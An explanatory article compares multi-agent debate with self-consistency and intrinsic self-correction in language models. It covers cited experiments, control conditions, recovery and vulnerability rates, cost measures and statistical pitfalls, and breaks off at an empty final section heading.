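# Multi-agent debate compared with self-correction and self-consistency in language models

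## How debate, self-correction and self-consistency work

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting more accurate answers from language models. Several agents, which can be copies of one model or different models, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote usually decides the final answer.

Self-consistency and self-correction are simpler alternatives to debate. In self-consistency, a model answers the question several times independently, and the most common answer becomes the final one. In self-correction, a model revises its earlier answer without input from other models or any outside feedback. Debate involves both multiple answers and revision, which makes its results hard to interpret.

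A language model writes its reply in small pieces and usually picks each piece partly at random, so it can reason differently and reach a different answer each time it is asked the same question. Self-consistency and debate both rely on this variation. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a word problem as an illustration that can serve for all three methods. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. One copy of ChatGPT got this right. Another set up the algebra wrongly, tried different values for the number of rubies, settled on 40 and answered 225.

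### Self-consistency

1. Send the model the question, with a request or worked examples that lead it to reason step by step.
2. Do this several times, so that each answer comes without sight of the others.
3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most common one.

Suppose five runs on the treasure chest problem end in 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595. The vote returns 595. If three of the five had ended in 225, it would have returned 225, because the procedure doesn't check the reasoning. The method works only if the right answer is the model's most frequent one, though it doesn't have to come up more than half the time.

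Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, drawing 40 answers per question from Google's PaLM-540B. Accuracy rose to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single answer generated by choosing the most likely next piece of text at every step. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the reply, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The main restriction is that a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for essays.

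### Self-correction

1. Send the model the question and keep its answer.
2. Ask the model to look for problems in that answer.
3. Ask it to answer again in the light of the problems it listed.
4. Stop, or repeat steps 2 and 3. The last answer stands, and there is no vote.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used this version on GSM8K, asking the model to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". One round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five. Simpler versions skip the written review. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, for example, show the model its previous answer and ask it to reconsider the question.

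The procedure succeeds on the copy that answered 225 if the review catches that 175 minus 35 is 140. It fails if the review finds nothing wrong. It can also do harm, because the copy that already had the correct answer, 595, is also asked to find problems. Huang and colleagues give one example of success and one of harm. In the first, the review changed a wrong $18 for party gift bags to the correct $24. In the second, it led the model to abandon a correct $75 for yogurt.

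*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general form of self-correction, in which one model writes a draft, then comments on it and rewrites it up to four times. The last version is kept. Across seven tasks, from dialogue replies to making computer code run faster, the average gain was about 20 percentage points, but on mathematical reasoning it was between zero and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step. On 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's comment on its own work was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. This report does not count methods with such an outside signal as self-correction, and uses the term only for what Huang and colleagues call "intrinsic" self-correction.

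*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine under test-time scaling, which means using more computing power when a model answers instead of during training. Self-consistency and debate also fit this description, so the number of answers each method generates matters when comparing them.

### Multi-agent debate

1. Send the question to each agent separately.
2. Send each agent the other agents' replies, reasoning included, and ask for an updated answer.
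3. Repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, each time with the replies from the round before.
4. Count the agents' last answers and return the most common one.

For maths problems, Du and colleagues begin the second message to each agent with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents", paste in the other agents' replies and ask the agent to use them as additional information. In their debate over a problem about a treasure chest, two agents first answered 225 and 595, so an immediate vote would have been a tie. After reading the other solution, the agent that had answered 225 accepted that there were 140 rubies but kept part of its earlier misreading, subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds and answered 560, while the other agent stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both answered 595.

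Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalize the procedure in *Debate or Vote*. Let y(i, t) be agent i's answer after t rounds of debate, and let V return the most common answer in a list. With N agents, a plain vote returns V(y(1, 0), …, y(N, 0)), and a debate of T rounds returns V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T)). A plain vote is therefore a debate with zero rounds, and adding rounds can only help by changing the answers that go into V.

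Debates also require a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues count three initial answers from three agents, six answers in total after one round of debate and nine after two. Du and colleagues' illustrations instead label the independent first answers Round 1, so three agents produce six answers in two rounds. Each agent also has to process its peers' replies as well as write its own. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten in which each agent received the answers and shortened reasoning of nine peers, so each team had 90 messages to process in every round of revision.

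### The debate experiments of 2023

Two groups published debate methods in May 2023. Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google, mostly used three agents and two rounds, all copies of the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their six tasks were:

- arithmetic expressions with six numbers (100 questions)
- GSM8K (100 questions)
- choosing a good chess move (300 games, scored by the chess program Stockfish)
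- short biographies of computer scientists (524 people, with ChatGPT checking each text against facts from Wikipedia)
- MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions (100 questions)
- naming a legal chess move (100 positions)

They compared debate with a single answer, with self-correction (which they call reflection) and, on the reasoning tasks, with a majority vote over three answers.

| Method | Arithmetic (%) | GSM8K (%) | Chess move quality | Biographies (%) | MMLU (%) | Legal chess moves (%) |
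|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 66.0 | 63.9 | 29.3 |
| Self-correction | 72.1 | 75.0 | 102.1 | 68.3 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| Vote over three answers | 69.0 | 81.0 | 102.2 | – | – | – |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 122.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task, while self-correction scored below a single answer on GSM8K and MMLU. The size of debate's lead over voting is less certain. On GSM8K the lead is four questions in a hundred, which could easily be chance given the reported uncertainties of 3.9 and 3.5 points on the two scores. The lead of almost 13 points on arithmetic is much less likely to be chance. Du and colleagues left out the vote on the three factual tasks because replies there are not easily comparable. This is reasonable for biographies, but MMLU answers are letters from A to D, which a program can count. Where they did include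 a vote, it used only three answers, fewer than the debate generated.

In debates run by Du and colleagues, accuracy on arithmetic rose with the number of agents, and with the number of rounds up to about four. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions for longer slowed agreement but improved the final answers. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was partly responsible.

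Liang, He and colleagues (2023) used a more adversarial form of debate in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to address a problem with self-correction that they called degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas through further reflection, even when the answer is wrong. In their method, one debater defends a view and another is told to disagree with it. A third copy of the model acts as judge, and there is no vote. The judge ends the debate when it finds a solution satisfactory, and otherwise extracts an answer after at most three iterations.

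Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, the task is to work out how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around another with three times its radius. The answer is four, though three looks right. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% of the puzzles with a single answer, 27.5% with self-correction, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. The stronger GPT-4 solved 51.0% without any of these methods. Debate's gain over self-consistency is sizeable, but the puzzles suit debate because an instruction to disagree is most useful where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The results give little evidence about questions where that first answer is usually right.

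Researchers have since produced many variants. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, sort them by who takes part, how the participants exchange messages and how they reach a decision. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems decide by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus, and that almost all stop after a fixed number of rounds. Researchers still use the plain format of Du and colleagues. In the *Minority Sentinel* (2026) experiments, three agents answer alone, debate for two rounds and vote. The *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) experiments follow Du and colleagues' 2023 prompts.

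*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had earlier proposed a different method, also called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. This method is meant to help the judge supervise systems that may be more capable than the judge, whereas peer debate is meant to improve the agents' own answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) develops this supervisory use for superhuman AI.

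### Four possible sources of a gain

Debate adds four things to a single answer. It draws more samples, which gives more chances to find the right answer. It has each agent reconsider the question. It shows each agent its peers' messages, which may contain a better argument or a persuasive mistake. Finally, it takes a vote, which filters out errors that only a minority of agents make. Self-consistency also uses extra samples and a vote, and self-correction also has the model reconsider the question, so only the peers' messages are unique to debate.

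Reading another agent's solution can change a model's answer for better or worse. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT debated with Bard, a Google chatbot, about how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB a minute. A restart interrupts the download 40% of the way through, takes 20 minutes and forces it to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After seeing Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. A vote between the two first answers could not have produced 160, although ChatGPT might have reached it by taking a second look without Bard's solution. In another example, someone overstates a concert audience by 20% and reports 48 people. One agent correctly answered 40, but it switched to 38.4 after its peer got that number by taking 20% off 48.

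Individual transcripts cannot show which outcome is more common, or whether the agent would have changed its answer anyway. Hao and colleagues point out that an agent may revise its answer when asked to reconsider, even without seeing a peer's response. It is therefore unclear how much of debate's gain comes from the content of peers' messages, and how much would remain with only the extra samples, the chance to reconsider and the vote.

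Du and colleagues' results do not establish how much of debate's gain comes from agents reading their peers' answers. On arithmetic, self-correction added 5.1 points to a single answer, a three-answer vote added 2.0 and debate added 14.8. Debate's gain exceeds the sum of the other two by 7.7 points, but crediting that difference to the peers assumes that revising and voting together gain no more than the sum of their separate gains. Du and colleagues did not test that combination. A test would need a team whose members each revise alone, as many times as the debaters do, and then vote.

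## Which controls separate peer influence from re-evaluation

In the no-peer condition, team members get the same revision prompt as the debaters but see no peer responses, and then they vote. Debate's lead over this team measures the gain from peer influence, while the team's lead over a vote on the first answers measures the gain from re-evaluation. Other controls test which part of a peer's message matters, or whether the same amount of computation would help more if used elsewhere. The table lists the main arms, which are the versions of the procedure that an experiment runs on the same questions.

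| Arm | What the model receives | What it shares with debate | What the contrast identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The question, once | Model and question | Debate minus single answer: the joint effect of extra samples, revision, peers and the vote |
| Vote over the first answers | The question, once per agent | First answers, vote | Debate minus this vote: everything that happens after the first answers |
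| Budget-matched vote | The question, once for every answer the debate generates | Number of answers, vote | Debate minus this vote: whether revising is a better use of calls than fresh answers |
| "Answer again" | The question, its earlier answer and a neutral request | Starting answer | Share of answers that change: random variation with the earlier answer in view |
| "Reconsider" | The same, with an explicit request to reconsider | Starting answer, request to revise | "Reconsider" minus "answer again": the effect of the wording |
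| No-peer condition | Its earlier answer and the debate's revision prompt, every round | Starting answers, prompt, rounds, vote | Debate minus no-peer: peer influence |
| Peers' answers only | The same, plus the peers' final answers | All of the above, plus the peers' choices | Answers only minus no-peer: the effect of knowing what others chose |
| Peers' answers with reasoning | The same, plus the peers' reasoning | This is ordinary debate | Debate minus answers only: the added effect of the arguments |
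| Reasoning from unrelated questions | Replies to other questions in place of the peers' messages | Format and approximate length | Debate minus this arm: the effect of relevant content |
| Neutral filler of equal length | Empty sentences in place of the peers' messages | Length | Filler minus no-peer: the effect of a longer prompt |

### Making the arms comparable

Hao and colleagues start each agent from one fixed answer and make three separate calls: one without peers, one with four peers' answers, and one with the peers' answers and reasoning. All three prompts end with the same request to reconsider, and none mentions a majority or the peers' reliability. However, the prompt repeats the agent's earlier answer without the reasoning behind it, so an agent in the third call sees four peers' arguments and none of its own. Some of the apparent effect of peers' reasoning could come from having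 any reasoning to read. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by giving each agent its full previous response both in debate and in the no-peer condition. They also test peers' reasoning with the final answer removed, because reasoning may affect an agent differently when it has already seen their answers.

The wording of the revision request also matters. Hao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions three times each, and two fresh answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. When they included an earlier answer in the prompt and asked the model to answer again, the answer changed only 8.8% of the time. Replacing "answer this question again" with "reconsider this question" raised that to 16.7%. Researchers who used the neutral wording without peers and the stronger wording in debate would mistake changes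 caused by the wording for peer influence.

Longer prompts can also change answers, whatever they contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna control for this by pasting in reasoning that agents wrote for unrelated problems. If debate does no better than this control, the relevance of the peers' messages isn't helping. The control is imperfect, because reasoning about another problem may still supply a useful arithmetic step or a reminder of the answer format. It also doesn't match debate in length, since teams of the small model Qwen2.5-7B read 11,073 tokens (words or parts of words) per maths problem in the control and 15,812 in debate.

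Neutral filler can match the length of the peers' messages exactly. In one test, Batra and colleagues replace the messages of disagreeing peers with "Let me work through this carefully", repeated to the same length. In another, they put the same filler in place of the agent's own reasoning, just before it must answer. The second test examines when an agent settles on its answer, so it can't serve as a control for the peers' messages.

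The two kinds of vote are easy to confuse. Batra and colleagues describe their vote as compute-matched, but it counts only the three first answers, while their debate generates nine more over three rounds of revision. A budget-matched vote would need 12 answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* does match the number of answers, comparing three agents that answer in three rounds, the first of them independent, with a vote over nine independent answers. Single-agent labels can also be misleading. The same paper's protocol has a follow-up message that asks a lone agent to double-check its answer, and any arm that uses this message is self-correction, even if it is labeled "single agent".

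### How recovery and vulnerability determine accuracy

Let a be the share of answers that are right before revision. The vulnerability rate v is the share of those right answers that become wrong, so a(1 − v) of all answers stay right. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that become right, which adds (1 − a)r. Therefore:

new accuracy = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − av. Revision helps only if (1 − a)r exceeds av.

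A high recovery rate therefore doesn't guarantee that revision improves accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one, so its recovery rate must be more than four times its vulnerability rate for accuracy to rise. In general, revision breaks even when the initial accuracy a equals r/(r + v), where r is the recovery rate and v is the vulnerability rate. In one set of debates on hard maths problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a recovery rate of 18.8% and a vulnerability rate of 6.9%, which puts the break-even point at 73%. With those rates, a team that started above 73% would lose accuracy.

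The choice of questions affects the starting accuracy, a, and therefore whether revision appears to help. When Hao and colleagues asked agents to reconsider without peers, about 24% of right answers became wrong and 22% of wrong answers became right. Accuracy still rose by 5.3 points because only 37% of the starting answers were right. Starting accuracy was this low because they used a second round only for questions on which agents disagreed. It would be higher if agents revised every answer, so a gain on disputed questions doesn't show that revision would help across all questions.

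Debate can beat a single answer even when seeing peers' answers adds no accuracy beyond re-evaluation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right. When it re-evaluates them without seeing peers' answers, it changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones (v) and corrects 25% of the wrong ones (r), which leaves 640 right. In debate, v is 15% and r is 32.5%, which also leaves 640 right.

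| Arm | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | – | 600 |
| No-peer condition | 60 | 100 | 640 |
| Debate | 90 | 130 | 640 |

Debate and the no-peer condition both score four points higher than a single answer, so comparing debate only with a single answer would make debate look successful. Peers do influence the answers, since debate repairs 30 more wrong answers than the no-peer condition, but it also turns 30 more correct answers wrong, and the two effects cancel. Reporting only debate's 130 repairs would make it look much better than it is.

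These totals don't show which individual changes the peers caused. Hao and colleagues try to identify them by counting a switch to a peer's answer as conformity only if the same agent kept its answer in the no-peer call. But an agent's replies vary from call to call, so one no-peer call is weak evidence that it would always have kept its answer, and some of the switches they count may be due to chance.

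The identity also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. These changes do not affect individual accuracy, but they can concentrate scattered wrong answers on a single option, which then wins the vote.

### Why individual gains can vanish in the vote

A gain in individual accuracy matters only if it changes which answer wins the team's vote. Suppose three agents answer four yes-or-no questions and then revise:

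| Question | Agents right before | Agents right after | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | Right | Right |
| B | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | 1 | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| D | 2 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

The number of correct individual answers rises from five to seven out of 12, but the majority vote is right on two of the four questions both times. The improvement on A doesn't change the vote because the majority was already right, and the improvement on B is too small to change it. The vote becomes right on C and wrong on D, so the total stays the same.

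Whether debate ranks above solo revision can depend on whether accuracy is measured for individual agents or for their combined vote. For Qwen2.5-7B on hard maths problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that individual debaters were about two points more accurate than agents that revised alone, but that votes among debaters were about two points less accurate than votes among agents that revised alone. Comparisons of debate with the no-peer condition therefore need a vote in both conditions.

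### Four measures of cost

Researchers measure cost in calls to the model, tokens generated, tokens read and elapsed time. Two methods that match on one of these can differ widely on the others. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gives these averages over five tasks for a debate with three agents and three rounds, compared with a vote over nine independent answers:

| Measure | Debate's cost as a multiple of the vote's |
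|---|---|
| Calls | 1.00 |
| Tokens generated | 1.06 |
| Elapsed time | 1.61 |
| All tokens, read and generated | 3.42 |

Debate takes longer because each round must wait for the previous one, while the nine independent answers can run in parallel. Debate's extra tokens come mainly from reading peers' replies. A vote using as many tokens as the debate could draw about 31 answers instead of nine, so matching the two methods by number of calls favors debate.

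The no-peer condition also matches debate on calls but not on tokens. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, ten agents answered in three rounds, so both conditions made 30 calls per problem. On hard maths problems, the Qwen teams generated 2,428 tokens in debate and 2,336 without peers, but they read 15,812 tokens in debate and only 3,060 without peers. Counting both, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. If reading a token cost a fifth as much as generating one, debate would cost 1.9 times as much.

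Methods that make the same number of model calls can still generate different amounts of text. On graduate-level science questions, debates in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* typically generated 60% as many tokens as the nine-answer vote, because agents reached a conclusion sooner once they had their peers' answers.

Averages can also obscure how many tokens the exchange adds. Hao and colleagues report 7,019 tokens per question for debate with reasoning, 57% more than the 4,469 for the no-peer condition. Both figures include 3,500 tokens for the first answers, and both average over all questions, although only about a fifth went to a second round. The second round alone used 3,519 tokens per question in debate and 969 without peers, so exchanging reasoning multiplied that round's token use by 3.6.

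### Paired tests and intervals clustered by question

Some questions are much harder than others, so a fair comparison uses the same questions for every condition and compares results question by question. Suppose debate gets 72 out of 100 right and the no-peer condition gets 66. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 22. Only debate is right on 12, and only the no-peer condition is right on six.

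McNemar's test, which Bertalanič and Fortuna apply, uses only the 18 questions on which the arms differ. If neither arm were better, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to six would occur about 24% of the time, so the six-point lead could easily be chance. If debate had instead won six questions and lost none, the lead would still be six points, but a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

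Copies of a model tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so their answers to one question aren't independent evidence. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, five answers carry only as much information about average accuracy as 1.7 independent ones. Treating all five as independent makes the accuracy estimate look more certain than it is.

Hao et al. and Batra et al. deal with this by calculating confidence intervals clustered by question. Each team draws questions at random from its own data, allowing repeats, until it has as many as it started with, and includes all the answers to each question drawn. It then recalculates the result. After repeating this thousands of times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

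By contrast, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran most of their comparisons three times on 100 questions, but calculated their intervals as if they had used 300 separate questions. For a score of 53.7%, this gives a margin of ±5.6 points. The correct margin is between ±5.6 and ±9.8 points, with the upper limit applying if repeated runs always agreed. They also pooled the runs this way in at least one McNemar test. Their smaller differences are therefore less certain than they look.

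The right unit to resample depends on what researchers want to generalize to. For teams of different models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* resamples the teams, which accounts for chance in which teams were chosen but not in which 100 questions they all answered. A repeat of the main comparison on a second set of questions partly addresses this limitation.

### Errors in measurement

Matched arms can still give a false result if one fails for technical reasons. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and models that reason at length can fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This leaves no room for a reply, so the agent returns an empty answer, which counts as wrong.

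Context-window overflow affected five of the 23 models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. In the worst cases, more than nine in ten final replies were empty. Debate scored 1.84 points below the budget-matched vote in the original runs. Leaving out the affected runs reduced the gap to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a larger window reduced it to 0.06, so the overflow caused almost all of debate's apparent disadvantage. The paper advises a window large enough for the number of agents times the number of rounds times the reply length.

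A limit on reply length can distort the comparison in either direction. Elsewhere in the same experiments, a software error gave eight reasoning models a tenth of the intended limit. On hard science questions, many independent answers were cut off, while debaters often finished because they could build on their peers' answers. Debate seemed to beat the vote among independent answers by 3.2 points. With the full limit, it trailed by 0.6 points, a difference that could be chance.

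In a trial by Bertalanič and Fortuna, the limit hurt debate instead. With at most 350 tokens per reply on hard multiple-choice questions, 82% of the final debate replies from Ministral-3-8B, a small Mistral model, broke off before giving an answer in the required format, compared with 30% without peers. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated these failures and cut debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. Their main results on these questions use the higher limit.

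Answers that a program can't read also bias comparisons between debate and a vote over the first answers. Batra and colleagues found that such answers were most common in the first round. Debaters can fix the format in later rounds, but the vote uses the first replies as they are, so debate can gain accuracy from the formatting alone. The team therefore raised the reply limit from an earlier protocol's 512 tokens to 2,048, and compared accuracy only on questions where every agent gave a readable answer in both the first and the last round. Restricting the questions this way removes the bias, but it probably also removes some of the harder ones, on which replies run longest.

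Finally, the program that extracts answers can record a peer's answer as the agent's own. If a debater writes that another agent chose B and then explains why the answer is C, a program that takes the first letter it finds will record B. This can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong, or the reverse, and it affects debate much more than independent answers, which have no peers to quote. The scoring program in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* takes the last answer the agent explicitly states.

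## Trials of self-correction without peers or outside feedback

Debate has to improve on what a model achieves by reviewing its own answer. In the best-known early trials, such reviews mostly lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the three-step prompt (answer, review, answer again) for up to two rounds. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts that the models had to recall from memory. The last column of the table gives the results when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

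| Model and test | First answer (%) | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) | Stopping once correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

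GPT-3.5's net loss on GSM8K was about 16 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance, since about a quarter of its answers changed. GPT-4's loss is harder to attribute to chance, because its wrong answers rose from nine to 22 out of 200. The collapse on CommonSenseQA probably has to do with the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question. A model told to find problems with its answer can easily switch to one of them.

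### Gains from correct labels and weak first prompts

Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar prompts. Two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on the correct answers, and RCI stopped revising as soon as an answer was right. Stopping there sets the vulnerability rate to zero, so accuracy can't fall and any lucky change to a wrong answer can raise it. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, two random guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of the wrong answers. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with access to the correct answers. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model.

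A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look good. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to use every concept, a single call reached 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

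In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and argued that a fair test must produce the first answer with the best available prompt and any information that the correction step can use. Several well-known papers did not meet these conditions. By this standard, they found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks.

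### Whether checking is easier than solving

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one at first. They argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives about the best answer it can. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem, and the extra text may lead it to a worse one.

The argument holds only if checking an answer takes the same ability as producing it. In some tasks checking is easier. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate, easier question. Kamoi and colleagues accept such cases but consider them exceptional. They found that in most tasks models could correct an error once they had reliable feedback, but couldn't generate that feedback themselves.

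Logical satisfiability problems are a clear case in which checking an answer is easier than finding one. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. Finding an assignment may require searching a huge number of combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models 234 such problems. Self-correction raised accuracy for all five, from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. However, only the second prompt told the models to check the clauses one by one, so a better first prompt might have produced some of the gain.

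Stav and colleagues also had two AI models rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy their answers are to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from self-correction (rank correlation 0.65). Accuracy rose by 12.7 points on arithmetic with times and dates and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which are hard to verify. Here too, the first prompt may exaggerate the gains, because it asked for a short answer on the open-ended tasks, and the later steps may have added reasoning that the first answer lacked.

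Training experiments also suggest that solving and checking are partly separate skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to produce solutions barely improved at verifying them, and some got worse. Models trained to verify their own solutions became much better at verification. A model can therefore solve a problem without reliably judging its own solution, which weakens the argument that a model able to correct an error would not have made it in the first place. This also explains why models not trained to verify their answers so often fail to correct them on review.

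### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to correct its own answers. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when they asked it to correct itself. Training it to imitate examples of successful corrections didn't help much. Some versions learned to leave their first answer almost unchanged, while others learned to fix the errors in the training examples but not the new errors they made themselves.

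Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. It has two stages:

1. Reward the second answer for being right, while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This stops the model from merely improving its first answer and repeating it.
2. Reward both answers, and add a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is positive for a repair and negative for a right answer turned wrong.

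After this training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first answer and 64.4% on the second. The vulnerability rate fell from 30% to 2%, while the recovery rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Training used the correct labels, but the model had no access to them in the test. Training on single answers raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8%, but a second attempt lowered it to 59.4%.

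Later work suggests that learning to revise can also improve a model's first answers. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B both to solve problems and to refine its solutions. On a hard set of competition problems, the model had a 44.1% chance of getting at least one of four first answers right, compared with 39.1% after a standard form of reinforcement learning.

### Models that reason at length before answering

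Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often checking their work along the way. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how much worse models are at fixing an error in their own text than the same error in someone else's. The gap was small or absent in reasoning models. Ordinary models seem to have much of the ability to correct themselves but don't use it. Appending the word "Wait" to replies from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, raised its accuracy on this test from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%. But the checking in reasoning models may help less than its length suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of the reflection after a reasoning model's first candidate answer merely confirmed that answer.

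Prompting reasoning models to revise their answers still changes their accuracy, usually by a few points at most, and whether it rises or falls depends on the task. In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed five reasoning models their previous answer, without its reasoning, and added "please re-answer". Every model gained between 1.0 and 1.8 points on average across four tests of maths, science and programming. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 79.7% to 82.0% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and from 74.0% to 74.8% on graduate-level science questions. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 80.3% to 83.1% on the AIME over four rounds. Its second replies there were 29% shorter than its first, so fewer would have hit the length limit, which could account for part of the gain.

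Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran 29 open models on three tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The third test was GSM8K. Nine of the models are clearly reasoning models, and their results divide by task:

| Test | Reasoning models tested | Rose after revision | Fell after revision | Median change (points) | Range (points) |
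|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9 | 8 | 1 | +1.6 | −0.3 to +6.5 |
| Corr2Cause | 8 | 6 | 2 | +0.9 | −6.1 to +11.2 |
| BoolQ | 9 | 1 | 8 | −0.6 | −9.5 to +1.7 |

Some of the gains may come from giving the model a second chance to complete reasoning that a token limit cut off. In one GSM8K run that Zhang examined, 650 of the 1,319 first attempts reached a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens before finishing.

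Stronger reasoning models gained little in the trials by Stav and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro went from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning tasks. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers and turned 9.3% from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. *RefineBench* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 got worse when it repeatedly refined its responses without guidance. From the second turn on, its reasoning contained much less checking. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports only marginal gains for reasoning models, but its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which most researchers class as a non-reasoning model.

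Ordinary models still lose accuracy in some recent tests of self-correction. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that GPT-4.1 fell from 66.5% to 64.5% on graduate-level science questions after reviewing its answers. Two-thirds of the answers it changed ended up wrong. They conclude that extra passes can't raise accuracy unless that share falls, but this doesn't follow, because changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. They also state that models very rarely changed a right answer. That is hard to reconcile with their totals, since 43 of GPT-4.1's 126 changes ended in a right answer and accuracy still fell.

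### Wording, outside feedback and repeated sampling

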